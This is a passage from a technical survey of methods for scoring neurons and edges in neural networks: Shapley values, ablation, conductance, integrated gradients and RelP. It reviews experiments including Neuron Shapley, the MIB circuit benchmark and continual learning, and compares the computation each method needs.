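There seems to be no published replication of the comparison, and no later study that reuses NeurFlow's group edges. Kwon and colleagues, who published Granular Concept Circuits later in 2025, also worked on ResNet50 but do not cite NeurFlow or compare their scores with it. They asked 33 people about the connections, and more than 90 per cent found them appropriate. They also traced an error much as in the bee example. ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, and switching off a circuit for soccer-ball features raised the logit for the right answer. Like the bee result, this supports the choice of neurons more than the strengths of the edges.

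NeurFlow's experiments cover only convolutional networks. Cao and colleagues outline how to extend the method to other kinds of network, possibly with attention heads as units, but leave this to future work. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for influential paths of neurons across the layers of transformers that process images, so it does not test scores for edges between groups.

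A direct test of Shapley values would be feasible on NeurFlow's graphs. If all other sources stay at their actual values, a target with 16 core neurons has 65,536 coalitions, and sorting those neurons into four separate groups reduces the number to 16. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a selected group of neurons in language models from three families, and finds that more than one group can be sufficient for the same task. That experiment measures answers to questions rather than the activation of a target group, but running every subset on a NeurFlow target would produce exact Shapley values, ablation scores and the effects of all joint knockouts from the same data.

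## Which scores find the most influential parts in other experiments?

The NeurFlow study did not estimate actual Shapley values. Several studies of whole neurons did, and found that removing the neurons with the highest values does a lot of damage. There is less evidence that other scores would have missed those neurons. Experiments on edges have mostly compared gradient scores with each other.

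### Neuron Shapley against conductance

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) reports the earliest large test. Ghorbani and Zou estimated a Shapley value for each filter in Inception-v3, using half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and tested the ranking on the other half. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, removing 20 cut it to 8 per cent, and removing 30 left the network no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

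They also ranked filters by conductance, at the time the leading gradient method for scoring neurons.

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
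| Filters removed to stop an attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping the attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The test with faces used SqueezeNet, a smaller network that labels faces as male or female. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised its accuracy on black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent. Ranking filters by conductance gave a smaller overall gain in accuracy and required removing 105 filters, many more than the Shapley ranking did. In the attack test, removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. However, Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the altered network would still work.

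The Shapley value did best in every comparison, but it had a built-in advantage. Ghorbani and Zou judged the filters by removing them and measuring accuracy, and the Shapley scores were averages of changes in accuracy after removals. Conductance can't use accuracy as its payoff because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

For example, the correct class might lead by 10 logits on one image, with one filter supplying 3 of them. On another image, it might lead by only 0.5, with a different filter supplying 1. A score based on logits would rank the first filter higher, but only removing the second would change a prediction.

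The attack test favoured the Shapley value even more directly. Its payoff subtracted the accuracy on unaltered images, which lowered the scores of filters that the network needed to classify them. Unsurprisingly, removing the top filters did less harm to accuracy on unaltered images.

The two methods also used different amounts of data for the overall ranking. Conductance used 100 images, while the Shapley estimates drew batches of 128 from a pool of 25,000. The carousel test is fairer because both methods used 25 images. But it measured accuracy on only 25 other images, so each image changes accuracy by four percentage points, and the gap after ten removals is 11 images.

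### Comparisons with leave-one-out and simple norms

Ghorbani and Zou tested three rankings that take less computation than Shapley values on four classes (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells). The payoff was the share of a class's images that the network recognized. The first ranking used the remove-one effect on this payoff, which they call leave-one-out. The second used the overall size (the L2 norm) of a filter's weights, and the third used that of its response. To find filters specific to a class, the Shapley method first excluded the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy.

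Removing the 40 filters that the Shapley method ranked highest for a class sharply reduced recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was more effective overall than the three alternatives, although *Neuron Shapley* reports this comparison only as curves.

The comparison with leave-one-out is the most informative in the study because both scores use changes in accuracy after removals and differ mainly in that the Shapley value averages over coalitions. The result is therefore evidence that averaging helps, but it may also reflect the coarse payoff. With 25 images, removing one filter from an intact network can change accuracy only in steps of four points. Removing most filters probably changes nothing, so their leave-one-out scores would be tied at zero. The Shapley estimates come from removing each filter many times from networks that are already damaged,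 where one more removal is more likely to change a prediction. A continuous payoff, such as the logit of the correct class, would have made the comparison fairer to leave-one-out.

The damage from removing top-ranked filters also depends on the network. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages redundancy. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of its top filters better, although removing 30 still ruined it. We therefore can't use this damage to compare two scoring methods tested on different networks.

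### Pruning and inactive neurons

Another way to test a set of neurons is to keep only those neurons and check whether the output is preserved. Some pruning methods use this test to search for the smallest set that preserves the network's response to an input. Khakzar and colleagues showed in 2021 that this set can include neurons that were inactive when the whole network processed that input.

The earlier backup example shows how this happens. The output is $p + q$, and the backup $q = \text{ReLU}(1 - p)$ is 0 in the intact network. If a pruning method removes the main part $p$, $q$ rises to 1 and the output is still 1. By this test, $q$ alone is as good an explanation as $p$ alone, although $q$ contributed nothing in the intact network.

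To demonstrate the problem in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It repeatedly scores every neuron by the size of its gradient times activation, then removes the lowest-scoring active neuron and leaves inactive neurons in place. They ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet images. After it pruned 90 per cent of the neurons, about 69 per cent of the remaining ones were neurons that had originally been inactive. This shows that the pruning objective allows such selections, but not that ordinary pruning methods often make them.

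They therefore also tested an existing method, distillation guided routing. It gives each neuron an adjustable gate, then trains the gates to preserve the output while keeping their total size small. When all the gates started at 1, about 8 per cent of the selected neurons had been inactive in the intact network. Random starting values moved the selection further from the neurons that had been active.

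#### NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the output instead. Their NeuronMCT score is the absolute value of gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Their NeuronIntGrad score uses integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and 50 steps. They describe NeuronIntGrad as an approximation to the Shapley value, but neither method samples coalitions.

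Both formulas give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so neither score can select one ahead of a neuron with a positive score. The bad algorithm and NeuronMCT also use the same formula, but the algorithm recalculates the scores after each removal and protects inactive neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence against a way of selecting neurons, not against a score.

Khakzar and colleagues also prove that an inactive neuron has a Shapley value of zero. Their proof assumes that the baseline is zero and all players belong to one layer. The neuron's activation then equals its baseline, so adding it to a coalition changes nothing. The result doesn't extend to the game in *Neuron Shapley*, where the baseline is a mean and filters in other layers can be missing.

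In one test, they restricted a network to 2 per cent of its neurons and generated an image that maximized its response. For a photograph of figs, both contribution scores selected neurons that reproduced the figs. Most of the pruning methods produced images resembling noise, although distillation guided routing did better when its gates started at 1.

The numerical tests concern pixels. Khakzar and colleagues held every neuron outside the selected set at its original activation, then used the gradient of the output to score each pixel. They tested the pixel scores in two ways:

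- **Least relevant first:** they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured how much the output changed. A good score should find pixels that barely matter.
- **Remove and retrain:** they removed the highest-scoring pixels, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. A good score should remove information that the network can't easily replace.

Both neuron-based methods did considerably better than the same two formulas applied directly to pixels. In the retraining test, the two methods did about equally well, so averaging 50 gradients brought little visible benefit over using one. Both also roughly matched GradCAM, a common method for highlighting the important regions of an image. These tests support the choice of neurons only indirectly because they measure the importance of the pixels identified using those neurons.

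### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values by sampling orders of units in three kinds of network. They call the method multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. The payoff can have many parts, such as the pixels of a generated image, and each unit gets a separate score for each part.

Their smallest networks recognized handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer. They trained some with regularization, a penalty on large weights meant to keep the network simple, and others without it. They repeated the training ten times for each setting. To remove neurons, they set their activations to zero.

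Penalties made networks with 200 hidden neurons rely mainly on a few of them. In networks with a penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to about 50 per cent, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly.

Dixit and colleagues also compared the Shapley values with the average size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In networks of up to about 50 neurons trained without a penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated. The correlation rose in larger networks and was high in networks trained with a penalty, especially one on the absolute size of the weights. Ranking neurons by weight would therefore probably have found many of the same neurons in the penalized networks, where removing neurons by Shapley ranking gave the clearest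 results. The study did not compare Shapley values with gradient scores.

#### Experts in a language model

The second experiment, which is closer to the problem of neuron groups, used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight blocks of neurons called experts, and a routing network selects two of them for each token. Dixit and colleagues treated each of the 256 experts as one player and sampled 1,000 orders. The payoffs were the model's performance on nine tasks, including adding large numbers, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

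One expert in the first layer had a high score on every kind of task. Average accuracy started at 87.8 per cent, and removing this expert reduced it by 16 per cent. Removing the other seven experts in that layer had no significant effect.

They then tested the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The intact model answered about 65 per cent of them correctly. Removing the 40 experts with the highest scores reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 with the lowest scores reduced it by only 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing only the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy.

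Dixit and colleagues calculated the scores on plain sums and tested them on word problems, which is a better test than reusing the original payoff. The top and bottom of the ranking differed greatly in this test. But they did not rank the experts by another method, so we don't know whether a simple remove-one score, or a count of how often the router selects each expert, would have worked as well.

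#### Filters in an image generator

The third network generated faces and had 1,987 filters. Dixit and colleagues measured each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 generated faces, then grouped filters with similar contributions. Removing a group linked to brown hair made the generated person blond, and removing one linked to teeth turned an open smile into a closed one.

Here the scores defined the groups, and removing a whole group had a recognizable effect, although Dixit and colleagues show this in individual images and don't measure a success rate. The same approach could group source neurons by their effects on a later layer, using the target neurons' activations in place of pixels, but they did not test this.

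### Shapley values for continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks without access to data from earlier tasks. Learning a new task usually changes weights used for earlier tasks, so performance on those tasks drops. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses Shapley values to choose which neurons to protect.

After each task, the method estimates every filter's Shapley value, with performance on that task as the payoff and the filter's mean response as the baseline. It then freezes the weights of the highest-scoring filters, so the network can still use them for later tasks without training changing them.

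They tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the harder version of the problem, the network must choose among all the classes it has learned so far. In the easier version, it also receives information about which task each image belongs to. The table shows accuracy after ten tasks made from ImageNet. NFL+ is the strongest competing method that stores no old images, and DyTox stores some.

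| Version | Shapley method | NFL+ | DyTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 41.30% | 38.42% | 40.15% |
| Task given | 57.82% | 51.36% | 59.40% |

The Shapley method's lead over NFL+ in the harder version is uncertain. Another table in the paper, on computing requirements, gives the method's accuracy there as 39.42 per cent instead of 41.30, which would reduce the lead from 2.88 points to 1.00.

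Vahedifar and colleagues put more weight on a comparison with Winning SubNetworks (WSN), which also protects part of the network for each task. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the Shapley method reached 79.76 per cent accuracy and WSN reached 64.00 per cent when each task could use half of the network. When each task could use only 3 per cent, the figures were 71.74 and 59.65 per cent. Neither method forgot earlier tasks, because both freeze the parts of the network those tasks need.

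WSN selects individual weights, while their method selects whole filters, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing neurons by Shapley value, although they argue that it does. Isolating it would require keeping the freezing procedure the same and changing only the ranking, for example to gradient times activation or a random order. Their other tests show that performance depends heavily on the freezing itself. Performance collapsed without it, and letting even 1 to 5 per cent of the frozen weights change caused large drops in accuracy.

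### Edges between neurons in a language model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for edges between individual neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". The payoff was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

They compared integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP runs the model normally, then calculates the gradient as if each nonlinear step had multiplied its input by a fixed number. For example, Llama's neurons use the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP records the value of $\sigma(x)$ on the actual input and treats it as a constant. It does the same with the weights that attention heads give to different tokens, and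 with the number by which the model rescales its activations.

In one step, each of these neurons still multiplies two signals. Suppose the signals are 2 and 3 and the recorded constant is 1. The output is 6, but gradient times activation gives 6 to each signal, for a total of 12. RelP halves these scores, so each signal gets 3 and completeness holds. With the constant fixed, the Shapley value also gives each signal 3, because neither produces anything without the other.

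RelP's completeness depends on Llama having no biases in these layers. For the earlier target $\text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$, treating the ReLU as a fixed multiplier gives the gradient-times-activation scores, which add up to 5 instead of 4.

#### From neuron scores to edge scores

To score an edge, RelP multiplies the source's activation by the gradient of the target. If $R_{s \to t}$ is the result, $a_t$ is the target's activation and $R_t$ is the target's own score for the output, the edge's share of the output is:

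$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{R_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,R_t$$

The flow divides the target's influence among its sources in proportion to what each supplied. Dividing influence this way failed for Shapley values in a small nonlinear network, because the target's effect on the output changed when a source was missing. RelP avoids this problem by holding the nonlinear steps fixed. The flow therefore describes how the signal divided on one input, but it may not predict the effect of removing an edge.

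Arora and colleagues first tested the scores for single neurons. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the payoff remained. RelP's selections were near perfect with about 200 neurons, and RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting.

For the edges, they started with the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example. They compared three scores:

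- integrated gradients with ten steps
- RelP including indirect effects, which pass through other neurons on the way to the target
- RelP for direct effects only

The direct version of RelP did best, recovering over 80 per cent of the payoff with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues call this 10 per cent of the candidate edges, but it would be at least 20 per cent by their own count of up to 500,000.

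The result favours RelP, but the comparison changes both the scoring method and whether indirect effects are included. As described, only the winning version of RelP excludes them. A score that includes indirect effects counts the same signal on the edge from a source to a distant target and again on the edges along the way, which could distort the ranking. The direct version of RelP also beat the indirect one, so at least part of its advantage comes from excluding indirect effects. The natural comparison would have been with integrated gradients restricted to direct effects.

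The test may also provide little information about individual edges. Arora and colleagues removed a neuron from the circuit once all its incoming or all its outgoing edges were gone. Their formula for testing circuits replaces the activations of neurons, not the signals on single edges. If they applied it as written, deleting an edge affected the result only when it led to a neuron being removed.

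#### Groups in the Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how a chat-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This suggests that the groups are meaningful nodes, but it does not test the strengths of the edges between them. Arora and colleagues consider their circuits still too large for people to interpret easily, and call for better ways to cluster neurons.

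### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies that choose their own tasks and measures are hard to compare, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks and five language models. One part tests methods for finding circuits whose nodes are attention heads and whole blocks of ordinary neurons. Many of the edges therefore join large groups whose boundaries come from the model's design.

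The benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from a method's highest-scoring parts. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The two measures are:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Some circuits outperform the full model, perhaps because they leave out edges that suppress the right answer. This improves their CPR, where higher is better, but worsens their CMD, the circuit-model distance from the earlier tests of Circuit Fingerprints, where lower is better.

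Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 and compared its results with published results for other methods. The table gives circuit-model distances. "Science" refers to easier and harder sets of exam questions. EAP and EAP-IG are the edge methods from earlier sections, with replacement values taken from another prompt unless marked otherwise. Node attribution patching applies the same kind of score to whole components.

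| Method | Two names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science (easier) | Science (harder) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
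| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP ties with plain EAP on average in the benchmark table, although Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP is the best attribution method. RelP beats every other method only on the harder science questions. They also report the best of several RelP variants, which gives it a slight advantage.

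Scoring edges gives much better circuits than scoring whole components, and for EAP, using values from another prompt instead of mean values nearly halves the distance. Both differences are larger than those among the leading edge scores in the table. Averaging gradients along a path does not reliably help, and it makes the results much worse on the science questions when the path runs between activations.

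#### Later results

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask optimization worked best for finding circuits. Mask optimization trains adjustable gates to find a small circuit that preserves the behaviour, much like distillation guided routing. The warning about pruning may therefore apply here too, since a circuit can score well on the benchmark by relying on backups that were idle in the intact model.

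In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition based on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits: combining several methods, and filtering out parts with unstable contributions. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe one way to combine methods, by taking the average, minimum or maximum of the methods' scores for each edge.

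A more recent method, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), learns its scores instead of calculating them with a fixed formula. The paper reports that the method's edge version ranked first on the official leaderboard in September 2026. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so developers can't tune their methods to it. The paper also extends the benchmark to individual neurons, which would make the benchmark more useful for testing scores between smaller neuron groups.

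The results for Llama 3.1 include no Shapley method, and there seems to have been no Shapley entry since. Circuit Fingerprints comes closest, but it uses Shapley values only to divide credit among a head's query, key and value.

Even exact Shapley values would not necessarily rank first on the benchmark, because it adds edges in a single order, from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose that edges $a$ and $b$ are redundant, so that either one alone supplies the same 1 to the output as both together, while edge $c$ independently supplies 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the benchmark would add both redundant edges before $c$. The circuit would recover 71 per cent of the output with one or two edges, and all of it with three. Adding $c$ second would recover everything with two edges. Ablation scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the benchmark would add $c$ first and recover 29 per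 cent with one edge and everything with two. Averaged equally over the three circuit sizes, the distance from full recovery is 0.19 for the Shapley ranking, 0.24 for ablation and 0.10 for the best order.

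## How much computation does each method need?

Shapley values can take a lot of computation, which is probably one reason why nobody seems to have entered a Shapley method in the circuit benchmark. Ghorbani and Zou name this as a drawback of their own method. But the amount depends mainly on the number of players, and for edges between two layers it can be surprisingly low.

We can roughly compare the methods by counting passes. A forward pass runs the network, or just the part between the sources and the targets. A backward pass starts from one number, such as a target's activation, and computes its gradient with respect to every earlier activation. A backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, or longer.

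### Exact values

Each source is either present or absent, so $n$ sources form $2^n$ coalitions. The exact Shapley value of even one source depends on all of these coalitions. Ten sources form 1,024 coalitions, 20 form about a million, and 512 form more than $10^{154}$.

*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) gives a figure of $10^{89}$ operations for a layer of 64 channels. This is roughly $64!$, the number of orders in which the channels can be added. Many orders share the same coalitions, and there are only $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, different coalitions. Evaluating all of them at a million passes per second would still take nearly 600,000 years. Ablation scores for the same layer need 65 passes, one for the intact network and one for each channel.

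### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace its general form to a 2009 paper by Castro and others. The method draws a random order, sets every source to its baseline, and restores the sources one at a time in that order, recording how much the payoff changes at each step. Each order takes $n$ passes and gives one marginal contribution for every source. The empty coalition takes one more pass, which all orders share.

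The estimates satisfy completeness after a single order, however inaccurate they are, so completeness doesn't show whether the sample was large enough.

If the marginal contributions of source $i$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the typical error after $M$ orders is:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

In the example $t = \text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$, adding $b$ raises $t$ by 0 in a third of the orders and by 1 in the rest, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.47. With 100 sampled orders, the typical error in the estimate of $b$'s Shapley value is 0.047, about 7 per cent of the true value of 0.67. Reducing the error to 0.7 per cent would take 10,000 orders.

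The original analysis of this error holds only as the number of samples becomes very large. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) supplies bounds for finite samples. A bound of this kind appears in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose context for a language model. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every one of the $n$ estimates is within this distance of its true value:

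$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

Here $B$ is the most that any one source can change the payoff. With 512 sources, 100 orders and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.45B$. Doubling the number of sources raises it only to $0.46B$, although each order then takes twice as many passes. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually much smaller. But scores tend to shrink as more sources share the same payoff, so an error that would be harmless with three sources can hide most of the differences between the scores of 512 sources.

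A simple way to reduce the error is to follow each random order with its reverse. If every piece of the payoff needs only one or two sources, one order and its reverse give the exact result, because each of the two sources that share a piece comes last once and gets that piece once. In the three-source example, which also has a piece that needs all three, using reversed orders gives half the variance of the same number of independent orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes a more elaborate method, kernel herding, which picks each new order to complement the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, its error falls in proportion to $1/M$ instead of $1/\sqrt{M}$, but the time spent choosing the orders grows with $M^2$.

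### The truncated bandit algorithm

Each sampled order of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 would take 17,216 passes, and each pass has to cover a batch of images to measure accuracy. *Neuron Shapley* reduces this computation in two ways.

With **early truncation**, the algorithm starts with the full network and removes filters in a random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it stops running the network and gives every remaining filter a contribution of zero for that order. Inception-v3 fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, so truncation avoids roughly 90 per cent of the passes. SqueezeNet, the face-labelling network, fails after losing about a fifth.

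Truncation leaves some credit unassigned, so the scores no longer add up to the network's full change in accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20 per cent accuracy in one place and 10 per cent in another. With the higher threshold, nearly 20 percentage points of accuracy are not credited to any filter. This probably matters little for finding the top filters.

**Sampling only undecided filters.** The goal is to find the top 100 filters, which doesn't require an accurate value for each of the others. The problem resembles that of a gambler choosing among slot machines (a "multi-armed bandit"), who should spend few coins on machines that are clearly bad. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average of its marginal contributions and a confidence interval around that average. After $t_i$ samples with variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$, the interval extends this far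 on either side:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat\sigma_i^2}{t_i}} + \frac{7R}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i - 1}$$

$R$ is the range of possible contributions. At each step, the algorithm finds the 100th largest average and continues sampling only the filters whose intervals contain it, apart from a small tolerance. Suppose the 100th largest average is 0.002. A filter with an interval from 0.004 to 0.006 is safely in the top 100, and one with an interval from −0.001 to 0.001 is safely out. A filter with an interval from 0.001 to 0.003 needs more samples. The algorithm ends when no filter needs more samples.

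On SqueezeNet, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for ordinary sampling. On average, a filter needed 8.7 per cent as many samples as with ordinary sampling, and the filters near the cutoff needed the most. The resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

The ordinary method needed so many samples partly because Ghorbani and Zou made the very cautious assumption that one filter could change accuracy by 100 percentage points ($R = 1$). They also required an error of at most 0.0001. With $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of the formula alone then requires about 86,000 samples, even for a filter whose contribution never varies. The two sets of values also agree closely, which suggests that the intervals are much wider than the real errors, as Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge. A plain sampler stopped after 10,000 orders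 might have produced a similar ranking.

The number of passes also differs from the number of samples. When every filter is sampled, consecutive measurements share a pass. An undecided filter surrounded by settled ones needs two passes, one before its removal and one after. Using 8.7 per cent of the samples could therefore take up to 17 per cent of the passes.

For Inception-v3, the algorithm ran for 3,000 orders, most of which ended before it had removed 1,500 filters. This makes about 4.5 million evaluations (the paper prints ten times as many), each on 128 images. The run took 21 hours on 100 machines, while conductance took 19 hours, and *Neuron Shapley* concludes that the two methods need nearly the same amount of computation. However, the study computed conductance separately for each filter. Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown in 2018 how to compute it with ordinary gradient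 software, where one backward pass gives the gradients for all filters. At 50 steps for each of 100 images, this would take about 5,000 backward passes.

Both savings are also smaller for edges between two layers. A target's activation often falls gradually as sources are removed, and removing a suppressing source can raise it again, so there may be no safe point to stop. If 1,000 targets share the same passes, a source's rank may be settled for one target but not for another.

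### Estimating Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a simple additive model to the payoffs. The model gives each source a fixed contribution $\beta_i$ and predicts a coalition's payoff by adding up the contributions of its members. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem as:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{0<|S|<n} \mu(S)\Big(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

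The contributions must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which guarantees completeness. With these weights, the best-fitting contributions are exactly the Shapley values.

With three sources, every coalition in the sum has the same weight of 1/3. In the three-source example, the payoffs are 2 for $a$, 0 for $b$ or $c$, 3 for $a$ with either of them, and 1 for $b$ and $c$. By symmetry, $b$ and $c$ get the same contribution $x$, so $a$ gets $4 - 2x$. The squared errors add up to:

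$$(2-2x)^2 + 2x^2 + 2(1-x)^2 + (2x-1)^2$$

This is smallest at $x = 2/3$, which gives $a$ a contribution of 8/3, as before.

An exact fit still needs every coalition, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the model to the sample. Each pass then provides information about all the sources at once. The error again falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's errors came almost entirely from random variation, and that the original method was more accurate than a version they designed to be unbiased. They also recommend pairing each coalition with its complement, the set of sources it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing is beneficial.

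*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. This version guarantees accurate estimates with a number of passes proportional to $n \log n$, and it had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP.

### Tests of the approximations

Adamczewski and colleagues tested approximations on two layers of a small digit classifier, with 10 and 20 filters. They tried every set of one to five filters to find the best set of each size to keep and the best to remove. They then scored how well the top of each ranking matched these sets, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A single ranking can't always match the best set of every size, so the table includes the best score any ranking could achieve.

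| Ranking | Keep, 10 filters | Keep, 20 filters | Remove, 10 filters | Remove, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one effect | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Removals of up to three filters | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Sampled orders | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.69 | not computed | 0.94 | not computed |
| Best possible ranking | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

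In the smaller layer, regression, sampled orders and the remove-one effect all did almost as well as exact Shapley values. The remove-one effect needs only 11 passes and was slightly better than the exact values at choosing filters to keep. In the larger layer, where the filters probably interact more, sampled orders did best among the tested rankings. The test covers only one small network, so it is weak evidence about layers with hundreds of channels.

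Removing up to three filters at a time is the least promising method. It needs over 22 million passes for a layer of 512 filters, and it ignores coalitions of intermediate size, so it does not approach the Shapley value as a larger sample would.

For larger networks, Adamczewski and colleagues estimated Shapley values by regression on 1,000 to 5,000 coalitions or by sampling just 5 to 10 orders. So few orders may be enough to choose which filters to delete, but they leave large errors in the individual scores. *Mechanist* (2026) advises researchers who use Shapley estimates for a model's inputs to report both the computation used and the approximation error, and the same advice applies to edges.

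### The cost of a full table of edges

Suppose we want to score the edge from each of 512 sources to each of 1,024 targets for one input. One forward pass per coalition gives the payoffs for all the targets. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that the only rule for several payoffs that satisfies the Shapley axioms is to apply the ordinary formula to each payoff separately. Sharing the passes therefore saves computation without changing what the scores mean.

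With $M$ orders, the table takes about $M$ times 512 forward passes, no matter how many targets there are. With integrated gradients, each backward pass gives the gradients of only one target, so $K$ steps take $K$ times 1,024 backward passes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests that scoring every neuron in a layer can be slow because standard software is designed to compute gradients of a single output.

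Forward-mode differentiation computes how a small change in one source affects all the targets, so it needs one pass for each source at each step.

| Method | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, 100 orders | 100 × 512 | 51,200 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps, backward | 50 × 1,024 | 51,200 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps, forward mode | 50 × 512 | 25,600 |
| Ablation | 512 + 1 | 513 |

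Both methods take 51,200 passes only because of the numbers chosen here, and the same number of passes doesn't make them equally accurate. The Shapley scores still have the random error of a 100-order sample, while integrated gradients with 50 steps usually follows the gradient quite closely. The counts also match only when there are many targets. If the payoff is a single output of the network, integrated gradients takes 50 backward passes, while the Shapley values still take 51,200 forward passes.

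Both methods have shortcuts when only weights and a ReLU separate the two layers. Each target's total changes at a constant rate along the straight line used by integrated gradients, so its values at the two ends determine the fraction of the line where the target is active. The score is the weight times the source's difference from its baseline times this fraction, which requires no backward passes. For Shapley values, restoring a source only adds its signal to each target's running total, so restoring all 512 sources in one order takes about as much arithmetic as one ordinary forward pass. The larger counts apply when there are more layers between the sources and the targets.

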